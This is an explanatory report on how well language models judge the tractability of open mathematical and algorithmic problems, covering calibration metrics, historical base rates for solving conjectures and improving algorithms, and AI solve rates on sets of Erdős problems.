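# Are language models calibrated about the tractability of open research problems?

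## Tractability judgments and how their calibration is measured

A tractability judgment is an estimate of the chance that a given solver, with a given budget and deadline, will solve an open problem, meaning a precisely stated question that the literature does not answer. Language models now give such estimates on request. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a month on a conjecture might ask a model, which might answer that the problem looks hard but approachable, with perhaps a 30% chance of success. Automated research systems also ask models similar questions without human involvement. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) describes a conjecture-generating system in which a reviewing model tries to settle each candidate statement, grades from 1 to 3 how far it would require new techniques, and returns a verdict such as "proceed", "revise"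 or "stop". Whether such answers should be relied on depends on how well they match the rate at which people and machines actually solve problems of that kind.

### Four questions in one

Calling a problem tractable can mean at least four things. One is that a solution exists. David Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. As the mathematician Ken Ono recounts in Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, logicians proved in the 1970s, largely through Yuri Matiyasevich's work, that no such procedure exists. The possibility that no solution exists matters less for conjectures, because a disproof settles a conjecture as surely as a proof does.

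Whether anyone will find the solution by a given date is a separate question that depends on how many people are looking and what tools they have. A still narrower question is whether a particular system will find it within a particular budget. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran language models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. At $50 per attempt, the models resolved 147 (30%). On a random subset of 100, at $200 per attempt, the best model resolved 44%. A forecast that ignored the budget could not match both rates. The mathematician's question is also of this kind, with the mathematician as the solver and a month as the budget, though whether a problem is "worth a month" also depends on how much the result would matter.

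Finally, a model may be asked which of two approaches is more likely to succeed. This requires only ranking them, and one approach can be ten times as likely to succeed as the other even when both will probably fail.

For a conjecture about graphs, a well-informed judge might give a probability of 0.97 that a proof or disproof exists, 0.25 that somebody will publish one within five years, and 0.03 that a single $300 run of a named model will find one this month. The judge might also give a probability of 0.8 that an algebraic argument will succeed before a probabilistic one, if either does. All four estimates can be correct at once. Each of the first three can't be higher than the one before it, because a successful run would count as somebody succeeding, and somebody can succeed only if a proof or disproof exists. If a model's estimates break this order, we can identify the error without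 waiting five years.

A recent result in theoretical computer science shows that whether a solution exists, when it will be found, and whether a given system can find it are separate questions. The 3SUM problem asks whether three of *n* given numbers sum to zero, and the textbook method takes time proportional to *n*². All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two of *n* points in a network, and the textbook method takes time proportional to *n*³. Decades of work had improved these times by only small factors, and the field had adopted as working hypotheses that no algorithm could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The field was therefore wrong about whether faster algorithms existed, but the long record of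 failure had given good reason to assign a low probability to finding one in any single year. An internal Anthropic research model found the algorithm in one session of 16 million output tokens, without human input, while assigned to a different problem in cryptography.

The choice of approach also mattered. The algorithm is a reduced version of a known matrix multiplication method that computes only the entries needed. The two authors had earlier tried the same idea without success on other algebraic identities, including the well-known one of Coppersmith and Winograd. An older identity due to Schönhage had the right structure. An expert who in 2025 gave a breakthrough a 2% chance for the coming year may have been wrong about whether one was possible and still reasonable about when it would happen. One outcome is not enough to distinguish a bad forecast from an unlucky one, so judging calibration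 requires many forecasts.

### Base rates, calibration and discrimination

A forecast naturally starts from the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. The cases the forecaster treats as comparable are the reference class, and the choice of class can change the answer by a factor of ten. The base rate for Adamczewski's sequence conjectures is 30%. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a run on 68 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the organisers selected in advance for interest and difficulty. With $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2, about 3%, and four other models resolved none. A conjecture about integer sequences that Erdős posed could reasonably be placed in either class, and there is no formula for choosing between them.

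Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should prove correct. Perfect calibration demands the same at every level. If *p̂* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a solved problem and 0 otherwise, then

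$$P(y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't, whatever the exact values. A forecaster can have either discrimination or calibration without the other. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a quiz-taker who gets 60% of the answers right and rates every correct answer 90% likely to be right and every wrong answer 80% likely. The ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they are far too high as probabilities. The conjecture-generating system's 1-to-3 grades can show discrimination, but they cannot show calibration until someone records how often problems with each grade are solved.

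### Three measures on ten problems

In a hypothetical test, a forecaster rates the tractability of ten open problems, and a system then attempts each one under the same budget.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 0.00 |

The stated probabilities add up to 7.4 expected solutions. The system found 2.

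The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The squared error is 0.01 for the solved problem at 0.9 and 0.81 for the unsolved one. At 0.8, it is 0.04 for the solved problem and 0.64 for each of the three unsolved ones. Each of the four unsolved problems at 0.6 adds 0.36. The total is 4.22, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.422. Answering 0.5 for every problem would have scored 0.25.

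Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the forecasts into groups, or bins, and averages the gap between mean stated probability and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

With one bin per row of the table, the gaps are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60, and their weighted average is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.54. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes ECE as the calibration measure that scientific publications usually report.

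AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\right)$$

Here *n*₁ is the number of successes and *n*₀ the number of failures. Two successes and eight failures make 16 pairs. The success at 0.9 ranks above seven failures and ties with one, for 7.5 points. The success at 0.8 ranks above the four failures at 0.6, ties with three and ranks below one, for 5.5 points. The result is 13/16, or 0.81. A result of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

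Two other forecasters on the same ten problems provide a comparison for these numbers. One always answers with the base rate, 0.2. The other keeps the original ranking but replaces 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 with the frequencies in the table.

| Forecaster | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.422 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always 0.2 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Original ranking, corrected numbers | 0.125 | 0 | 0.81 |

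A forecaster who always answers 0.2 is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in choosing among the ten problems. The original forecaster's probabilities do help with that choice, though they would badly mislead anyone who planned for seven solutions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found this second pattern in a real model's forecasts about open conjectures, reported in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*

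Fleming and Lau use a decomposition of the Brier score from the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration penalty, minus resolution, which measures how far the bins' success rates spread around the overall rate. For the original forecaster, this is 0.160 + 0.297 − 0.035 = 0.422. Correcting the forecasts removes the calibration penalty of 0.297 and leaves the resolution unchanged. However, the correction in the table uses outcomes that the forecaster could not have known. A real correction would have to come from earlier problems and might not carry over to new ones.

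Each measure can mislead on its own. When events are rare, a forecaster can get a good Brier score without skill. Assigning zero to all 68 Erdős problems would have scored 0.03 for GPT-6 Astra's run, with no insight into which two would be solved. A Brier score therefore means little without the base-rate forecaster's score on the same list for comparison. ECE depends on the bins. If a forecaster gives 0.52 to ten problems that are all solved, and 0.58 to ten of which only one is solved, a single bin from 0.5 to 0.6 yields an ECE of zero, and two narrower bins yield 0.48. AUROC depends on the mix of problems, because almost anyone can rank a routine lemma as more tractable than P versus NP. When few problems are solved, a single different outcome can also change AUROC substantially. In the example, it would have dropped from 0.81 to 0.56 if the system had solved one of the problems rated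 0.6 instead of the one rated 0.8.

### Two hypotheses about the training corpus

The text that language models learn from could bias their tractability judgments in either direction. Surveys and problem lists describe certain questions as notorious or beyond current methods, and those descriptions stay in the training data after the methods have changed. Corpus pessimism is the hypothesis that texts calling a problem hard, open or hopeless lead a model to underrate its tractability. Journals mostly publish attempts that worked, and corpus optimism is the hypothesis that this leads a model to overrate the chance of success.

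Decades of failed attempts are real evidence that a famous problem is difficult, so a low stated probability for one does little to support corpus pessimism. The hypothesis predicts that, among problems a system solves equally often, the model will state lower probabilities for those with a more pessimistic literature. It also predicts that hiding a problem's name and reputation, without changing the mathematics, will raise the stated probability and bring it closer to the actual solve rate. Finding no difference, or finding that the stated probabilities for notorious problems are already above the solve rate, would count against the hypothesis.

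If corpus optimism explains models' overconfidence, their stated probabilities should exceed observed frequencies most in fields that seldom publish failures. The gap should narrow when a model is given a representative sample of failed attempts. Equal overconfidence in fields that do publish failures would be evidence against this explanation. Overconfidence alone is weak support because it has other possible causes. Guo and colleagues found it in networks that classify photographs and were trained on no literature, and the miscalibration grew with network size.

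Both hypotheses can hold for the same model. It may underestimate the tractability of famous problems because of their reputation, and overestimate that of obscure problems, which have no reputation to lower the estimate. Averaged over a mixed list, the two errors could cancel and make the model look well calibrated, so a fair test has to report results for famous and obscure problems separately.

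The errors can also differ by question. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns each published advance into separate questions about whether it will happen, by what mechanism, by what detailed method and when. One advance concerned a class of compounds that strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered that no such result would appear by December 2025, chose the wrong mechanism from four options, and dated the result to November 2029, when it had actually appeared in December 2025.

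Wu and colleagues found that, across six models, predicted dates were too late on average and the models were substantially overconfident. Overconfidence about a yes-or-no answer means too much certainty in either direction, so it can accompany pessimism. A model that is 95% sure an advance will not happen, and is wrong, is both overconfident and pessimistic. A model that expects its own proofs to succeed far more often than they do is more clearly optimistic. The same model could well predict dates that are too late and be too hopeful about its proofs.

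### Kinds of evidence

Historical records of how long conjectures stood, or how fast algorithms improved, help estimate when problems will be solved and give base rates for human effort. They are little help in estimating what a current system can do on a fixed budget. Measuring that requires runs in which researchers fix the list of problems beforehand and count the failures. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes one such run, on 200 conjectures sampled from recent mathematics preprints. The account of the 3SUM discovery covers a single successful session, so it can't be used to calculate a solve rate.

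Self-forecasts, in which a model states the probability that it will solve a given problem, test calibration most directly once someone has run the attempts. By 2022, researchers had found that models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly, but the evidence came mostly from questions with known answers. Other tests use advances made after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, so the model cannot have read about them. Comparisons of research ideas have a model pick which of two proposals worked better, which measures discrimination but not calibration. Expert judgments provide a baseline for a model's errors, since specialists may make larger ones.

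Experiments that keep a problem fixed and vary the rest of the prompt come closest to testing corpus pessimism directly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports an informal example. Four mathematicians spent several months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and improves them by trial and selection. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said the system worked better when the prompt included some encouragement. That is an impression from daily use, and a proper test would count successes on the same problems with and without the encouragement.

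## How often open problems were solved and algorithms improved in the past

Mathematicians keep unusually good records of their open problems. They usually record when a conjecture was stated and, if it has been resolved, when it was proved or disproved. One can use the time between these dates, across many conjectures, to estimate how likely a conjecture is to be resolved within the next ten years. This is the chance that anyone in the profession resolves it, given however much effort mathematicians choose to put in.

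### Two estimates for famous conjectures

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected the dates of 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, after dropping 16 whose dates they could not establish. By January 2012 mathematicians had settled 60 of them, and 84 were still open. The simplest model of such data is that mathematicians settle open conjectures at a constant rate λ, whatever the conjecture and however old it is. The chance that a solution arrives within *t* years is then

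$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Hisano and Sornette could not reject a model in which conjectures are solved at a constant rate of 0.01 a year. At that rate, a conjecture takes 100 years to solve on average, half are solved within 69 years, and an open conjecture has about a 9.5% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of being solved in any given ten years.

If the rate is constant, a conjecture that has been open for 150 years has the same 9.5% chance of being solved in the coming decade as one stated last week. That is a strong assumption, and the data are too thin to test it. Hisano and Sornette also fitted three other families of curves, and the differences in fit were not significant. One was the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. With the parameters they report, the ten-year chance is 5.7% for a new conjecture, 10.5% for one that is 41 years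 old and 6.7% for one that is 153 years old. For the oldest problems, the lognormal estimate is therefore nearly a third lower than the constant-rate estimate.

The research group AI Impacts did a similar exercise, which Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes. The group gathered conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020 and applied a Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method for waiting times that have not all ended. A conjecture that is 60 years old and still open shows only that its wait is longer than 60 years. Leaving it out would bias the answer towards short waits, and entering it as a 60-year wait would do the same. The Kaplan–Meier method uses each open conjecture up to its present age and no further:

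$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here *Ŝ(t)* is the estimated share of conjectures still open *t* years after they were stated. The product runs over the ages *tᵢ* at which conjectures were solved, *dᵢ* is the number solved at that age, and *nᵢ* is the number that had reached that age unsolved.

Suppose a list has five conjectures. Mathematicians solved one after 10 years and another after 40, and the other three are still open at ages 20, 60 and 90. All five reached age 10 and one was solved then, so the estimated share still open drops to 4/5. Three reached age 40 and one of those was solved then, so the estimate drops to 4/5 × 2/3, or 0.53. The 20-year-old conjecture counts in the first step but not the second, because it has not reached age 40. Looking only at the two solved conjectures would give an average wait of 25 years and wrongly suggest that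 every conjecture is solved within 40.

AI Impacts found that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted its data closely. At that rate, about 0.0059 a year, an open problem has about a 5.8% chance of being solved within ten years (1 − 2^(−10/117)).

Two studies that both started from Wikipedia differ by a factor of 1.7 in the yearly solution rate. Choices made in fitting the data can change the rate by that much. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures on their list grew by about 2% a year. If that growth is steady and the solution rate is constant, the ratio of solved to open conjectures settles at the solution rate divided by the growth rate. The data they fitted, which left out waits shorter than 20 years, had 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones, which implies a solution rate of 0.0105 a year. The full list, with 60 solved and 84 open, implies 0.014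 a year, or a 13% chance of solution within ten years. The historical record therefore suggests that a famous conjecture has roughly a 5% to 15% chance of being solved per decade.

### P versus NP by 2024

The P versus NP problem asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly find the answers to any problem whose answers it can quickly check. Stephen Cook, Leonid Levin and Richard Karp gave it its modern form around 1971. In December 2010, *New Scientist* published a forecast by Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland that gave it a roughly 50% chance of being solved by 2024. Hisano and Sornette report that the estimate was based on how long 18 famous problems had taken to solve. One reader objected in the magazine's online comments that a sample of only solved problems is biased. A later published reply pointed out that the method also assumes the process of solving problems is stable, although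 the number of mathematicians and the quality of their tools had grown over the centuries the data covered.

Hisano and Sornette corrected the sample by including open conjectures and arrived at 41%. They describe the calculation as also allowing for the growth in the number of mathematicians, but the figure is what the constant rate gives by itself for the 53 years from 1971 to 2024:

$$1 - e^{-0.01 \times 53} = 1 - e^{-0.53} \approx 0.41$$

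This is the chance that somebody in 1971 should have given to a solution by 2024. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without one. Under a constant rate those years no longer count, and only the 12 years from 2012 to 2024 matter:

$$1 - e^{-0.01 \times 12} = 1 - e^{-0.12} \approx 0.11$$

If the rate grows by 1.8% a year from 2012, matching Hisano and Sornette's figure for world population growth, this rises only to about 12.5%. The lognormal curve gives about 12%. So Hisano and Sornette's own model supported a forecast of a little over one in ten, and the published forecast was nearly four times as high.

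The error grows with the age of the problem. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The constant rate gives an 81% chance of a proof or disproof by 2024 if the count starts in 1859, but 11% if it starts in 2012, the same as for P versus NP. A forecaster who always counted from the year a problem was stated would give the highest chance of a solution to the problems that had gone unsolved longest.

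P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). One unsolved problem is weak evidence against a forecast of 41%. The stronger objection is that the forecast concerns a question nobody was asking in 2012.

### Which conjectures get onto a list

Both datasets contain conjectures that people thought worth listing, and this selection could bias the estimated rate in either direction. Bergal notes that an old conjecture is perhaps more likely to be remembered if somebody solved it, which would make the estimate too high. Especially hard conjectures may also be more notable, which would make the estimate too low for conjectures in general.

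Hisano and Sornette found direct signs that their list was missing easy conjectures. If the number of new conjectures grows by 2% a year, recent ones should outnumber old ones by a predictable margin, but the list had too few recent ones. They concluded that it probably left out many conjectures that mathematicians had settled within a few years or decades. Conjectures solved within a few years seldom get encyclopedia entries. A solution rate of 5% to 15% per decade is therefore probably too low for the ordinary conjecture at the end of a research paper, which is the kind a mathematician is most likely to ask a language model about. The size of the error is unknown because nobody has kept a list of these ordinary conjectures.

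A solution rate averaged over two centuries would understate the present rate if more mathematicians were now working on each problem. But the number of new conjectures grew at about the same pace as the population, so the attention each conjecture received may have changed little. In Hisano and Sornette's fits, the cumulative number of solutions grew by 3.5% a year between 1850 and 2000, faster than the number of conjectures. Mathematicians could have become more productive, or the difference could be the ordinary lag of a young list, on which solutions start late and then catch up. Hisano and Sornette write that detecting a rise in productivity would require a more realistic model of how new conjectures arise.

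### The rate in 2026

All of these estimates describe a period in which people did the work. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) measured how quickly that was changing by searching all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 for statements disclosing the use of AI. The share of papers disclosing a substantive contribution from AI, such as constructing a proof, rose from 1.39% in March to 14.09% in August. The true shares are probably higher, because this method misses undisclosed use.

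The papers with substantive AI use contained 717 records of named open problems. By the papers' own descriptions, 510 were fully resolved (329 proved and 181 disproved), 93 were partly resolved, 103 were still open and 11 were unclear. People rarely write papers about problems they failed to solve, so the 71% that were fully resolved is not a solve rate. Of the 329 records with a known date, only 92 concerned problems from before 2000. Most problems in this sample were much younger than the famous conjectures that Hisano and Sornette used to estimate their rate.

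A list of problems fixed in advance is a better check on whether the rate has changed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven Millennium Prize problems, including P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could later add a problem because it had been solved or remove one because it had been forgotten. When Trefethen (2026) surveyed the list in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* in August 2026, only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved, in 2002. Counting the years each problem had been open since 2000, that is one solution in about 160 problem-years, or 0.006 per problem per year. Each problem's chance of being solved within ten years is then about 6%, close to the AI Impacts figure. An estimate based on one solution is very uncertain, but it gives no reason to think the historical rate was wrong for problems of this kind.

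Two more problems were solved within the next three months. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) attributes "enormous historic significance" to this event. At a rate of 0.01 solutions per problem per year, the chance that at least two of six open problems are solved in a given quarter is about 1 in 10,000. A fairer figure is about 1%, because about a hundred quarters had passed since 2000 and a pair of solutions in any of them would have looked just as striking. The old rate almost certainly no longer holds for this list.

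The new rate for P versus NP is much harder to estimate. The whole record since 2000, three solutions in about 161 problem-years, implies a 17% chance of a solution within ten years. Counting only from September 2026 gives two solutions in little more than one problem-year, which would make a solution within ten years nearly certain. The longer window averages over two very different periods. The shorter one begins just before the successes it counts, and using it requires assuming that the remaining problems resemble the two that were solved, which may have been the ones best suited to current methods.

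The new rate also depends on money in a way the old one did not. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. A laboratory can choose which problems to spend that much on, so estimating the yearly chance of a solution partly means forecasting the laboratory's plans.

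### How often algorithms improved

Unlike a conjecture, which is settled once, an algorithm can improve many times, so the record has to cover both how often improvements came and how large they were. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) compiled the most comprehensive such record. They identified the main subfields of computer science from courses at 20 leading universities, then used 57 textbooks on those subfields, dating from the 1960s onward, to find problems important enough to teach. They traced the histories of these problems through more than 1,137 research papers. This produced 113 algorithm families, each containing the algorithms that solve one problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items.

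Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement if it lowered the worst-case time complexity, which is how fast the number of steps grows with the input size *n* on the hardest inputs. Changes from *n*² to *n* log *n* and from *n*^2.9 to *n*^2.8 both counted. They left out algorithms that give approximate answers, run on quantum computers or spread the same work over more processors.

On average, a family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Sherry and Thompson do not give an exact count of families that never improved, but just under half showed little or no improvement even on large inputs. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. These were mostly problems whose first algorithm took exponential time, which is impractical for all but tiny inputs, and for which somebody later found a polynomial-time algorithm.

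For the median family, performance on inputs of a million items improved by an average of 15% a year over decades, but most years brought no improvement. Sherry and Thompson call the improvements "large, but infrequent". The maximum subarray problem, which asks for the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum, is typical. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that took time proportional to *n*³. Two improvements in the next two years reduced this to *n*² and then *n* log *n*, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that takes time proportional to *n*. For a list of a million numbers, the total gain is a factor of about a trillion. No method can have a lower complexity than Kadane's, because any method has to read the whole list.

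Improvements became less frequent over time. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families known by then. For the 2010s, Liu (2021) puts the share at 7% in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, which uses the same 113 families. These two figures alone do not show that the field was running out of ideas.

Liu tested another explanation, that many of the algorithms could not be improved. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm for a problem can beat a certain complexity, and an algorithm that reaches the bound is optimal. For 64% of the families, the best algorithm was already optimal, and for another 15% the remaining gap was small. If all the improvements of the 2010s were in the 36% of families whose best algorithm was not yet known to be optimal, researchers improved about 19% of those families in the decade, compared with 7% of all families.

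Some of the optimality results are conditional. The standard method for aligning two DNA sequences has taken time proportional to *n*² since 1968, and in 2015 two teams proved that no method can be substantially faster if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, is true. Liu counts such cases as optimal because most computer scientists believe the conjecture. Two other working hypotheses, about 3SUM and shortest paths, turned out to be false in October 2026, so a conditional lower bound should lower the forecast probability of a faster algorithm, but not to zero.

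The base rate also depends on which resource is measured. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to 118 families and looked at memory use instead of running time. Nearly 80% of the families had no improvement in complexity after their first algorithm. This may be partly because researchers paid little attention to memory, since only 14% of the papers that introduced algorithms analysed their memory use. There was also less to gain, because in 84% of families the best algorithm already needed working memory at most proportional to the input.

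Researchers who accept approximate answers have found improvements at a steadier pace. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, surveyed 118 problems and found that approximation had substantially improved 8% to 12% of them in every decade since the 1970s, with about a fifth benefiting in all. For example, the travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of *n* cities. An approximate method guarantees a route at most 1.5 times the shortest in time proportional to *n*³, while every known exact method takes exponential time. A model that calls this problem intractable is right about exact solutions, but it would badly mislead someone planning deliveries, for whom an approximate route may be good enough.

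### Machine-learning leaderboards

Improvements come faster on machine-learning leaderboards, which rank systems by their scores on a shared test, called a benchmark. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) covers 1,552 improvements to the best known results on 435 benchmarks, up to November 2021. That is about 3.6 improvements per benchmark, most of them within a few years, compared with 1.44 per algorithm family over several decades.

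Gains shrank as records accumulated. Erdil and Sevilla measured them on a scale where halving a small error rate counts about the same whatever the starting rate. In their fitted model, the typical fifth improvement is about 40% as large as the first. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that someone will soon break a record but overestimate how much they will improve on it. The series were too short to show whether the decline follows this curve or a steeper one.

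Progress was not always smooth. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) sorted 1,079 curves of record benchmark results in computer vision and language processing by shape. Of these, 460 (43%) rose more or less continuously, 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off, and 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump. For the last group, a forecast of no change would have been nearly right for years and then missed the jump.

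These curves came from the popular benchmarks. Ott and colleagues included only benchmarks with at least five records over at least a year, whereas about half of the 3,765 in their collection had results from fewer than three dates. Leaderboard scores also have a maximum, much as algorithms have lower bounds. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and classed nearly half as saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best systems. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. A long run of past records is a poor reason to expect another when the leading score is already near the maximum.

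### Several base rates for one problem

Suppose a researcher asks how likely it is that someone will find a faster exact algorithm for a textbook problem within ten years. The best known algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the input size, and nobody has proved that this is optimal. The historical record supports at least five different answers.

| Reference class | Ten-year rate |
|---|---|
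| All algorithm families in the 1970s (Liu) | 33% |
| All algorithm families in the 2010s (Liu) | 7% |
| Families in the 2010s, without those known to be optimal (calculated from Liu) | up to 19% |
| Families with cubic algorithms, 1940–2019, improved to quadratic (calculated from Sherry and Thompson) | 14% |
| Famous conjectures, settled either way (Bergal; Hisano and Sornette) | 6% to 10% |

The fourth row compounds a yearly figure over ten years. Sherry and Thompson found that a family whose best algorithm was cubic had a 1.55% chance each year of moving to a quadratic one, or about 14% over ten years. This figure leaves out smaller improvements, such as from *n*³ to *n*^2.7, so the rate for any improvement would be higher.

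The answers differ by a factor of more than five, but some are better than others. The 1970s rate comes from the early years of the field, when many problems had only a crude first algorithm. The 7% includes families whose algorithms could not be improved, and the researcher already knows that nobody has shown this problem to be one of them. The last row treats "no faster algorithm exists" as a famous conjecture, but it isn't one for most textbook problems. The third and fourth rows remain, and they give a starting estimate of roughly 15%.

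A class can also be too narrow. Restricting it further, to cubic problems on graphs that researchers have studied for at least 30 years, might leave only three cases, and the base rate would then be either zero or implausibly high. The researcher has to stop narrowing while there are still enough cases to count and no known fact about the problem clearly sets it apart from them.

The data in all five rows also come from before AI systems did much of the searching. If AI doubles the yearly rate of improvement, a ten-year chance of 15% becomes 28%, and if it multiplies the rate by ten, the chance becomes 80%. Uncertainty about that multiplier is larger than all the disagreement in the table. The solve rates of current systems can reduce this uncertainty in a way that old records cannot, but they depend just as heavily on the choice of problems.

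This makes it hard to infer from a single low estimate that a language model is biased. If a model's training data end in August 2026, they include only one Millennium problem solved in 26 years. Giving each of the others a 6% chance per decade agrees with that record, even if the record is now a poor guide. Telling the model about the two solutions from the autumn should then raise its estimate. If it doesn't, an outdated base rate is not enough to explain the estimate.

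## How often AI systems solve the open problems they attempt

Announcements of AI results in mathematics have seldom included the number of failed attempts, which is needed to calculate a solve rate. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Terence Tao's complaint, in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, that "successes are announced and failures are not". The number of attempts is known for a few runs, and their solve rates range from under 1% to 70%. Most of that spread comes from which problems the organisers chose, how much they spent and what they accepted as a solution. Anyone scoring a model's forecasts of its own success therefore needs the solve rate for the same problems, budget and standard of proof.

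### Sixty-eight Erdős problems at $300 each

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Paul Erdős's problems, chose the problems for *FrontierMath Erdős*. From the 652 then open, he picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult, with no upper limit on difficulty. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Five models made one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, a model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

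GPT-6 Astra's 2 successes are a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 10%. This result is consistent with a forecast that gave every problem a 1% chance, and also with one that gave every problem an 8% chance.

The score depended partly on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the organisers charged its use at the rates of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that reached the nominal $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. With the extra money, the model disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405, but the organisers left this result out of the score. At a limit of about $550, the same run would have scored 3 of 68, or 4%.

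That third conjecture, number 1 in Bloom's catalogue, dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, ...). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, but GPT-6 Astra showed that no fixed fraction works for every such set.

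### What repeated attempts found

The organisers then made further attempts with the same model, less systematically and often with larger budgets. These attempts raised the number of conjectures resolved at least once from 2 to 5, or 7%, and total spending from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000. Including failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each.

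| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

A 3% solve rate could mean that every attempt on every problem has a 3% chance of success, or that a few problems are nearly certain to be solved and the rest are nearly hopeless. The repeated attempts clearly support the second reading. Across the whole table, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, about 7%. If every attempt had had that chance, the probability of a given problem being solved in all six of its attempts would have been about 1 in 7 million.

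A forecaster who answered 3% for every conjecture would have been well calibrated on the original run, but one who knew the model's abilities perfectly would have given problems 74 and 126 close to 100% and most of the others close to zero. Problem 74's reputation would not have helped a forecaster. Bloom had picked it as one of the hardest on his site, and Erdős and two colleagues had suspected the opposite answer, yet GPT-6 Astra settled it in every attempt, once for $47.

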